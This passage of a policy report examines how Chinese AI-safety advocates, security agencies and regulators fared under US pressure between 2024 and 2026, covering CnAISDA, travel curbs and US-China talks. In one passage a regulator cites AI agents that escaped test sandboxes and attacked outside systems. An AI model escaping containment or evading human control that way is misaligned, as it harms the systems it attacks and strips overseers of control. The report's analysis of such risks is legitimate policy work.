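| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | A system to supervise and regulate AI safety | None, though the official explainer mentions jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | "Unprecedented" risks, with no details |
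| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Risk management over an AI system's whole life cycle, again with monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches |

Over these two years, the three texts became more specific about the measures they promised but hardly more specific about the dangers. None mentions an AI system escaping human control, the danger that most worries Yao and Zeng. A regional official came closer to the scientists' language in a *People's Daily* article on the plenum, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

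Nobody outside the system can trace the wording to the four advocates. The plenum met only a month after the BAAI conference, too soon for the panel there to have inspired its decision. The decision also placed AI alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, and the officials who manage those problems have their own reasons to want early warning and emergency response. The Five-Year Plan mostly repeated what Xi had said a year earlier, which fits the view that he set the direction himself at least as well as the view that scientists were steadily persuading him.

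Still, the trend is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Under the test set out at the start, wording from advocates of risk cooperation should disappear from official texts as US pressure rises. The Politburo session was held the same month Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and its official summary was the first Chinese government text to mention unprecedented risks from AI. The summary also called for self-reliance in advanced chips. The Five-Year Plan likewise makes home-grown chips a foundation of AI policy and includes a commitment to manage AI's risks. Self-reliance advocates gained in these texts, but not at the expense of the people worried about safety.

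Some of those people adopted the language of security. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University who had taken part in unofficial talks with American think tanks, argued in a Party-run magazine that China should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. Two months later he told an audience at Alibaba that China and the United States could still work together on AI safety. Lu used the security label to get leaders to take the risk seriously, so classifying AI as a security question does not always shut out those who favour cooperation.

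### What CnAISDA had become by late 2026

Money, staff and legal powers are stronger evidence of influence than words in a plan, and CnAISDA has much less of that evidence. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 follow-up by Singer and colleagues, found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. By then, an official of the NDRC, China's planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA, which settled one doubt about its status but did not provide any funding.

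CnAISDA also cannot make a company submit a model for testing. The CAC's rules for AI services open to the public let it do so, but its tests have dealt mostly with political content. Some of CnAISDA's members do test models for severe risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing such risks and an analysis of how Chinese and foreign models performed. The laboratory ran its tests partly on software from the British institute. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from that year's Shanghai conference, notes that the laboratory also builds models that compete with those it might test. It finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a rival's model before release.

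CnAISDA's founders presented it in Paris as a place where Chinese experts and foreigners could meet. Seventeen months after its launch it was still that, and its own activity had mostly consisted of events. At the 2025 conference it hosted panels and reissued voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, was missing from the second round. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed meeting on testing and standards for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao opened it by describing his team's work on automated testing, and Xue gave a talk.

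Observers at the 2026 conference disagreed about how much this mattered. Triolo thought China was building a working network of testers and standards bodies, and that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He called Xi's comments on AI safety at the opening "groundbreaking", and said a leading safety researcher had joked that he could have written them himself. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information. He said AI companies treated safety as a compliance issue, and that loss of human control was largely absent from their priorities.

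These reports are compatible if the scientists have influenced speeches more than they have influenced companies or regulators. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also found that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Fu's centre, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control", a sign that the discussion is still young.

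If Beijing mainly wanted global standing, CnAISDA may also have a competitor in the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries founded the organisation in July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai and a focus on developing countries. No major Western democracy joined. Xi presented it in his first keynote speech to the Shanghai conference. The organisation gives China an international role that doesn't depend on American or British scientists attending, so it could make the advocates' foreign contacts less valuable to the leadership.

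### How Washington raised the cost of contact

In January 2025 the US government placed Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, on the Entity List. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments made at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, in which developers promised to say what level of risk would make them act. In March 2025 the government added BAAI, a founding member of CnAISDA and the host of the conference where Chinese experts had welcomed the idea of an institute.

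Officials usually justify such listings by citing an organisation's links to a foreign military, and these two organisations were not listed for their safety work. Zhipu had also earned little credit by signing the Seoul commitments, which no Chinese signatory had fulfilled by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers. But the listings did not encourage other Chinese organisations to take up safety work in the hope of better treatment.

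The Entity List restricts trade and technology transfers. It does not prohibit an American scientist from attending a panel with someone from BAAI, but an American who explains to a BAAI researcher how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge might wonder whether that counts as a transfer. AI Frontiers predicts that this uncertainty will discourage contact, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how many meetings or projects the listing has prevented.

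American visa policy was an obstacle before the chip controls. The first Trump administration made it harder for Chinese scientists and engineers to live and work in the United States, partly to keep technology from the Chinese armed forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment. These measures mainly affected people who wanted to study or take jobs in America. They probably matter less to a senior professor attending a two-day conference, especially since it can be held in Europe.

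The clearest case of American sanctions damaging scientific contact came in March 2026, when the California foundation that runs NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, announced that it would no longer accept papers from organisations under US sanctions. These included Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US sanctioned entities*. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars to attend that year's conference and redirect the money to conferences in China and to foreign ones that respected the rights of Chinese scholars.

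NeurIPS withdrew the rule after four days, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that the damage had lasted and that some Chinese scientists had refused invitations to help oversee the conference's review of papers. This resembles the pattern in the ratchet argument about chips, since a brief American restriction produced a Chinese response that outlasted it. But the Chinese body that acted was a scientific association defending its members' dignity, with no evident wish to give the security agencies more control. NeurIPS also covers the whole field of machine learning, so the boycott is fairly weak evidence about the smaller group that works on severe risks.

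American politics also weakened the advocates in a way that had little to do with China. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA made its debut, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The director of the American safety institute had resigned soon after President Trump took office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions. One of Chinese scientists' better arguments for a safety institute had been that the Americans had one. Officials in Beijing could now answer that the US government seemed to be losing interest in AI safety.

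### How Beijing restricted travel

Chinese authorities imposed more direct limits. In early March 2025, GZERO Media (2025) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and other technology centres were advising leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. The officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal how advanced China's technology was, or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent in 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at American request.

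DeepSeek held some of its researchers' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the start of these controls to 2026, while other reports put it in 2025. According to accounts of Bloomberg's reporting, by May 2026 senior researchers at other private companies also had to hand in their passports, and AI staff needed approval before going abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval before international travel* notes that China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, heads of state-owned companies and senior researchers at public institutions. Extending such restrictions to private employees was new.

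In late September the authorities extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking, even for short trips. InternetUA (2026) gives the fullest account of that Bloomberg story, and the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (2026) also covered it.

A separate regulation, announced in July in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), took effect on 15 September 2026. In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan stress that the authorities may not stop people merely because of their job or employer. Others worry that its wording is vague. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in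 Singapore, said outsiders would learn how broadly China interprets the rules only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). By 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that tracks the regulation, had found no report of anyone using the new power.

The claim fits the timing of only the earliest of these limits. The advice against visiting America came between the listings of Zhipu and BAAI, when US pressure was rising. But China expanded its controls on private companies in May 2026, the month Trump visited Beijing, and extended them to families within days of another summit in September. If China were mainly reacting to American hostility, it would have had less reason to tighten controls then.

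Fear of losing people and technology explains the later limits better. InternetUA reports that officials became more worried after Meta agreed to buy the AI company Manus, a sale Beijing later blocked. Meta's bid was hardly a hostile act by the US government. Planners who want to replace foreign technology would object to such a sale for the same reasons as counter-espionage officers. The limits may therefore reflect the priorities of self-reliance advocates as much as those of the security agencies.

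Under the September regulation, the commerce ministry can now decide who may not leave China. Immigration officers, who answer to the Ministry of Public Security, enforce the decision, as they already did for other exit bans. Press reports on the informal travel limits mostly refer to "officials" or "authorities", so attributing those limits to the Ministry of State Security would be a guess.

### The talks that continued

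The unofficial Track II talks have continued, which suggests that the advocates are not losing permission to meet Americans. The longest-running series on AI and security brings together Fu's centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It met 14 times between October 2019 and February 2026, about once every six months, through three American administrations and several rounds of chip controls. More than 40 people attended the latest of these meetings, in Munich, according to CISS (2026). They discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks, and the possible consequences of terrorists or other non-state groups misusing AI.

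Other channels also stayed open. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records joint recommendations from a digital economy dialogue that covered AI and semiconductors. In August 2026, Chinese officials and scholars met American participants in Beijing for a semi-official dialogue that included AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

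Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two American participants in the Tsinghua series, described their experience in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Hass said some rounds seemed to make no progress while others moved ahead suddenly. Edelman called the wider political relationship a constant headwind, but he thought such talks were useful because experts could explore ideas that governments remained free to disown. That freedom also means Beijing risks little by permitting them, so it might let its scholars keep travelling to the talks even if it ignored their advice.

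Some evidence suggests that officials listened. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua series with helping to prepare the official talks in Geneva in 2024. Before Trump's visit in May 2026, the Party's own newspaper, the *People's Daily*, described AI safety as a challenge that the two countries shared, according to AI Safety in China. The scholars had been arguing this for years.

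### What the advocates say about US pressure

Several of these experts have said that rivalry makes their work harder. Announcing CnAISDA in February 2025, Fu wrote that geopolitical tensions cast a shadow over scientific collaboration and that few people could see much promise in such collaboration. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, makes the most direct argument in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). She writes that Americans risk narrowing the room for cooperation on shared dangers if they treat China only as a rival in AI. She adds that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult, just when it is most needed, if every advance in AI looks like one side's gain and the other's loss.

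Fu and Xiao were both writing in English for foreign readers, and they had an obvious interest in persuading Americans to ease pressure on China. Neither was describing her own standing in Beijing. Their statements show that advocates of risk cooperation blame US pressure for some of their difficulties, but they are poor evidence that officials stopped consulting anyone because of it.

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai suggest how recommending cooperation with the United States could damage a Chinese scientist's reputation and influence. Several people told him that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because companies short of chips test less thoroughly. Others were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. A scientist who recommends a joint safety project has to answer both objections, and each new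 American restriction makes that harder. But the people Graylin met were still discussing cooperation with an American visitor, and he heard unprompted support for an international AI testing standard, perhaps linked to the UN.

### Did they gain access and lose contact?

Yao, Xue and Fu's colleagues at Tsinghua have a better platform at home than they did in 2022, and they still meet foreigners in Munich, Geneva and Shanghai. The new travel limits have mainly affected engineers and executives at private companies such as DeepSeek, few of whom were prominent in talks on AI risk.

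The four scientists' gain in access is also limited. CnAISDA gave its founders an official role abroad, and leaders now use more of the language of AI risk. But the public record does not show that Xi or the Politburo consults the four more often than before, and no law gives their network power over a Chinese company.

The strongest evidence against the claim about US pressure is that this limited progress occurred while the chip controls were in force and Washington was adding Chinese AI organisations to the Entity List. Defenders of the claim may be right that the advocates would have gained more without American hostility. The Bletchley summit, where Britain included China, did more for them than any meeting from which the United States excluded it. But severe US chip controls did not prevent Beijing from accepting Britain's invitation or from rewarding the people who could make use of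 it.

The restrictions on company researchers could matter more for cooperation than what happens to a few professors. Scholars can agree on what "loss of control" means without knowing how DeepSeek trains its models, but they would need help from the engineers who built those models to agree on how to test them or what to do after an accident. Those engineers now need permission to leave the country.

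## How security agencies took up AI risk

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's counter-espionage service, has warned publicly about AI since 2023. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published a long essay on controlling the technology's dangers. These warnings cast doubt on the claim about Beijing, which assumes that security officials stand in the way of the scientists who worry about AI risk. The warnings cover some of the scientists' concerns but give little attention to an AI system escaping human control.

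### The ministry's early warnings

On 16 November 2023 the Ministry of State Security posted an article on WeChat about AI and national security. Cai's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* reports that the article listed data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation, along with effects on the economy and the armed forces. The ministry asked for stricter laws and a crackdown on crime, and wanted China to promote global governance of AI.

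The article appeared the day after Xi met President Biden in San Francisco. According to the Chinese statement, the two governments promised there to cooperate on AI governance. Washington had increased its pressure a month earlier by tightening chip controls, but the ministry's wording was in line with the promise to cooperate. Chinese officials tend to repeat the leadership's latest position, so this is weak evidence of what the MSS itself wanted, but the ministry was willing to endorse international work on AI when Xi did.

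Chen's next major statement, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's top theory journal, treated AI as a weapon. It appeared on 15 April 2026, the anniversary of Xi's security doctrine. According to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), Chen sorted the threats to China into foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. He pointed to the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which armed forces had used AI to combine intelligence, recognise targets and support decisions. He wrote that security work should move from reacting to threats towards early warning and "proactive shaping".

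That war involved American military force but was not aimed at China's technology sector. Chinese security officials would have had to study AI's role in it even if Washington had never restricted chip exports to China.

### The regulator's framework

By then the CAC had gone much further into AI risk, the scientists' subject. In September 2025 two bodies under it, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Contributors included experts from research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

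A new appendix on the principles of trustworthy AI begins with loss of human control. It calls on developers to build in human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also warns that AI models pick up some knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from their training data, which terrorists might extract, and proposes removing sensitive material in these fields before training.

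*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and alter them. A flaw in a popular open model can therefore spread to products built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. For these risks, the framework proposes only better assessment of how flaws spread, which would not stop a criminal who already has the weights.

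The framework is not binding, but TC260's earlier work led quickly to rules. The committee published version 1.0 in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale.

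Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly for Chinese officials and developers. The CAC released it during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than waiting for UN meetings the following week that would have offered a foreign audience. Its domestic focus makes the framework better evidence of real concern than a speech to diplomats would be. But it covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which matter most.

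The framework's revisions responded to technical changes, especially the spread of open models and the arrival of models that reason step by step. The new version came out a year after the first and two months after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, so US pressure does not explain its timing.

Sheehan and Singer also suggest that security officials might share the scientists' main fear, because an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. Officials whose first duty is to protect Party rule could take that danger seriously even if they cared little about the rest of humanity.

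### Chen's six risks

Chen's essay on AI appeared in a CAC magazine on 13 September 2026. Caixin reprinted the opening, in which Chen quotes Xi's instruction that China must keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI. Xi gave that instruction at the Politburo's April 2025 study session.

Chen summarises Xi's views under eight headings before turning to the dangers. In Cowhig's English translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), innovation is "the primary driving force" and security the baseline requirement. Chen also endorses self-reliance and the whole-nation system of state-led research, and does not ask China to slow down.

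The table is based on the Chinese text of the risks carried by the financial website JRJ. The last column is an interpretation, since Chen does not sort the risks this way.

| Risk | What Chen describes | Hostile actors or the technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" spreading rumours with deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts | Mostly hostile actors |
| Cyberattack | Models that find software flaws and write malicious code quickly, in the hands of some countries and organisations | Both |
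| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence services collecting data; Chinese users giving sensitive data to foreign AI products; insecure AI agents | Both |
| Unequal development | Countries using entity lists, technology controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back | Hostile governments |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, bias, unclear responsibility and outdated laws | Mostly the technology |
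| Warfare | Armed forces using AI, with the Iran war as the example | Both |

Chen mentions foreigners or hostile forces in describing five of the six risks. Even the first, to political security, is hard to separate from foreign threats, because "hostile forces" could include Chinese critics whom the Party suspects of foreign backing.

Loss of human control is not one of the six, although Chen had a strong political reason to include it. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi had called for AI to remain "always" under human control, according to Xinhua. Chen mentions AI agents only as a way for data to leak. His example is open-source tools nicknamed "lobsters", which became very popular in China in early 2026. He worries that an outsider could use one to take over a user's device.

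Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, had presented a different list of risks at a press conference. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面), says she described five: the technology's inherent unreliability, sudden jumps in ability, agents with too much access to computers, misuse, and "technological hegemony". When discussing sudden jumps in ability, Wang warned of extreme loss of control. She cited recent cases in which agents undergoing safety tests had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attacked real systems outside.

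Four of Wang's five risks would exist even if every government were friendly to China, so her list is much closer than Chen's to the scientists' concerns. This difference probably has more to do with the two agencies' work than with anything Washington did, since Chen's job is counter-espionage and Wang's is regulating networks. But both officials listed American technology restrictions as a risk of AI, whereas Cai's account of the 2023 MSS article includes no such complaint. US pressure may therefore have added that item to the official list without determining the rest.

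### What Chen asked for

China Daily gives the fullest English account of Chen's proposals. He wanted closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also called for research on AI trends and on basic technologies such as chips and software, and for faster work on specific laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight.

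In that account he does not ask for new powers for his ministry, and several of the proposals would create work for other agencies. The CAC already runs cybersecurity reviews and registers AI services, so it would have a good claim to the platform. The NDRC already coordinates AI policy between ministries. More chip research would mostly benefit advocates of self-reliance. The MSS does some testing for cyber vulnerabilities and could ask for a share of the monitoring.

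Chen's wording also came largely from the Politburo and the latest Five-Year Plan, which had already promised monitoring and early warning. He may have been helping to carry out a decision Xi had already made. If so, the essay is better evidence of the leadership's priorities than of a contest between the MSS and anyone else.

His proposal for laws on research is more distinctive. Such laws could narrow or end the research exemption in the 2023 generative AI rules. They could also serve the scientists' purposes, because a model can do harm before its release, and the escapes Wang described happened during safety tests.

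### What prompted the essay

The best-supported explanation for why security agencies took up AI risk is the hacking ability of new American models. Chen said that two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked a new stage in which attackers and defenders would both rely on automated systems. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen was concerned that such models put China's critical infrastructure at risk by reducing the cost of attacks and the skill they required.

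In another demonstration, a small team of programmers in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, which could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf News, describes this as one of several developments that changed how Beijing saw AI's dangers. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told AFP that jumps in ability, prominent incidents and the automation of AI development had all made the subject a higher priority.

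The incidents in which agents escaped from tests seem to have influenced the CAC more than the MSS. Wang used them to argue that extreme loss of control needed close attention, while Chen left them out of his list of risks.

Western warnings that AI could wipe out humanity probably mattered even less. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic posted the most widely discussed one on a Monday, apparently 14 September, the day after Chen's essay appeared. Other warnings were circulating by 11 September, when Cowhig posted an item on American and Chinese press coverage of them. But a minister's essay must take some time to write and clear, and human extinction is not among the risks Chen lists. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the accompanying calls to slow AI down. Trump did not want to slow down either, and told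 reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead.

US pressure does not explain the essay's timing well. In September 2026 Washington was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and Trump and Xi were due to meet eleven days after the essay came out. The new limits on overseas computing came two months later. Chen's complaint about entity lists and technology controls was already an old one.

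The essay may have appeared when it did because the CAC holds its cybersecurity week every September. Wang spoke at the press conference for the 2026 event. An essay on AI security by a senior official would have suited the CAC's magazine that month regardless of events abroad.

An American product thus seems to have changed Chinese policymakers' priorities, as ChatGPT did when it helped bring the NDRC into AI regulation. Chinese officials may not always distinguish a powerful American model from a hostile act by the US government. Washington gave them a reason to link the two in June 2026, when it barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos and a related model called Fable. For about three weeks, no Chinese company could lawfully use either model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Chinese officials could fear such a model more if only Americans could use it.

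### Controls on exporting Chinese models

Beijing soon considered a similar step. On 7 July Reuters reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had discussed export controls on AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. Weaker models would need a licence, and stronger ones would be controlled and monitored more closely. The ministry also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter American chip controls, summarises the Reuters report.

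The proposal covered both open and closed models. Open models would be hard to control because a government cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded. It would have to stop companies from publishing the models, which would undermine the strategy that has made Chinese models popular abroad, including in the United States.

FDD attributes the discussions to Beijing's growing concern about the hacking ability of Chinese companies' own models. If so, they were a response to the danger, described in Framework 2.0, of criminals retraining an open model. But the penalties for distillation would mainly protect Chinese companies' technology, and Beijing was already tightening control over other technology exports and outbound investment. The proposal therefore had both safety and self-reliance motives, and FDD's summary does not show which was stronger.

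It also did not come from the MSS. The commerce ministry led the talks and would presumably issue the licences. Any new controls could also extend the ministry's power under the September exit rules to stop people from leaving China. Security officials might advise on which models were dangerous, but the clearest gain in authority would go to the commerce ministry.

Xi still supported open models despite the discussions. On 13 September, the day Chen's essay appeared, Caixin reported that Xi had made five proposals for the BRICS group of countries, including open-source and widely accessible AI. Chen's essay also called for the "open sharing" of technological achievements. Beijing was thus considering limits on its strongest models while promising other countries access to Chinese AI. It could do both by keeping the most capable models at home and releasing weaker ones, as American companies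 have often done.

FDD also reports that Chinese cybersecurity firms aligned with the state called on the country's laboratories to build models as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, and that Z.ai deployed products with similar abilities. This is sensible from a security official's point of view, since China could use such models to fix its own systems. But each such model also gives attackers another tool, particularly if its developer publishes the weights.

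### Do security officials help or hinder work on AI risk?

Public statements suggest that security officials do not oppose work on AI risk. Chen asked for early warning, security reviews and new laws, which he had no need to do if he thought the subject was a distraction. The MSS and the police also have legal powers and large staffs, whereas CnAISDA, the network of scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, cannot make a company hand over a model. Planners would also find it harder to ignore a warning from the minister of state security than the same warning from a professor.

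Greater attention to shared dangers could help cooperation too. Sun Chenghao, whose centre at Tsinghua has long held unofficial talks with Brookings, told AFP that both countries were starting to understand AI risks more realistically and felt more urgency about working together. Sun has an interest in such talks, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat. But scholars who propose discussing automated hacking with Americans look less naive if a spy chief has called it a threat to China.

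There is also good evidence that security officials present shared dangers as foreign ones. Chen named two American models and no Chinese ones, although Z.ai had already deployed products with similar abilities. A Chinese model that finds software flaws is as useful to a criminal as an American one. Chen's warning about espionage gives officials another reason for secrecy, because a Chinese lab that shows foreigners how its model failed a safety test may also reveal how it built the model.

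Chen favoured foreign cooperation through fair international rules and technological exchange, and opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers". China Daily's account of his remarks includes nothing about joint safety tests or telling other governments about accidents. The cooperation he described would mostly give China better access to technology. Wang was even more wary of foreign testing, and accused certain countries of producing false test reports to discredit other countries' models. A regulator who believes that will hesitate to let foreigners evaluate Chinese systems.

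Fu Xiaoqiang, head of the MSS's think tank, called for closer coordination between the Party's science and security commissions. This could bring scientists' warnings to senior leaders sooner, but it could also give counter-espionage officials a say over what those scientists may tell foreigners. China was already restricting some AI researchers' travel at the time.

US pressure may matter more here than it did to the timing of Chen's essay. Sun said China worries that others will use "security" to restrict its technological development. American officials have justified chip controls and blacklisting on security grounds, which makes that suspicion easier to defend in Beijing. Chinese officials can then support strict safety rules at home and still distrust an American who proposes safety rules for both countries.

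If US pressure strengthens the MSS, the likely result is therefore less sharing of information about AI risk, rather than less attention to it in Beijing. The effect would also depend on the type of risk. The MSS takes cyberattacks most seriously, but China and the United States spy on each other in this area and have the most to hide there. Loss of control would be easier to discuss because neither government wants it, but in 2026 the CAC was more concerned about it than the MSS was.

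If the CAC's emergency centre ran the monitoring platform that Chen proposed, it could exchange at least some incident reports with its foreign counterparts, as such centres commonly do after cyberattacks. If the MSS ran the platform, Chinese officials might learn of dangerous AI behaviour sooner, but scientists outside the ministry, both Chinese and foreign, would probably hear little about it.

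## Official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments have opened official talks on AI twice. The first talks, in Geneva in May 2024, ended after one meeting. The second began in 2026, during a series of summits between Trump and Xi, and have produced a plan for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Who speaks for a government in such talks is one of the few signs of influence within it that outsiders can see.

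### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the Party's central foreign affairs office, the science and industry ministries, the NDRC and the CAC. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their team included technical experts.

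Most of the agencies that write China's civilian AI rules therefore sent someone to the talks, but a specialist in relations with America spoke for them. China did not list the Ministry of State Security (MSS) or the police among the participants.

The Americans wanted to use the talks to compare views on the risks of advanced AI and how each government managed them. They had told reporters beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. The Chinese objected to those restrictions and wanted the United Nations to have a leading role in governing AI. After the talks, the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had protested against American "restrictions and pressure". In August 2024 the two governments spoke of a second round at a suitable time, but none had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

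US pressure was rising when the delegations met. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. On the day of the talks, 14 May, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including 50% on chips and 100% on electric cars. A Chinese official who came home recommending another round of talks would have had to explain what the first had achieved. According to the claim, this is how pressure hurts people who favour cooperation.

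But the talks also suffered because Yang's department, which could protest about chip controls, was poorly equipped to discuss how to test a model. The American presidential election was less than six months away, which gave both governments a reason to wait. The foreign ministry normally handles talks that the State Department helps to lead, so US pressure does not explain why diplomats led for China.

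### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI risk without a second Geneva meeting. At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the summit.

The two governments reached this agreement two years after Washington imposed its chip controls, which it had since tightened, so US pressure had not ruled out every agreement. However, this one was easy to accept because it included no inspections and required neither government to change anything it was known to be doing.

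Sixteen days later Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Beijing retaliated the next day in trade, where it had leverage, by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It did not withdraw from the agreement on AI and nuclear weapons.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the official talks. The two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety, but two months later neither side had announced much about it (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

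Relations had improved since the trade truce of late 2025, and Washington was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. But hostile measures continued up to the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on three Chinese satellite-imagery firms for helping Iran strike American forces, and several Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. In a memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

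Beijing told its companies not to comply with the US refinery sanctions, yet in the same month it received Trump and agreed to talk about AI.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 16 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington was open to discussing shared AI risks with China that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He Lifeng as head of the Chinese delegation and describes the AI discussion as part of the economic and trade consultations.

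Besides AI, the negotiators had to deal with critical minerals and a tariff truce that was due to expire on 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Lim and Kok reported the next day, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), that the two sides had come away with a proposal for a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

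At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could compete in AI but had even more room to cooperate. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes him as saying they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He also wanted them to continue their dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Trump replied that AI mattered to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

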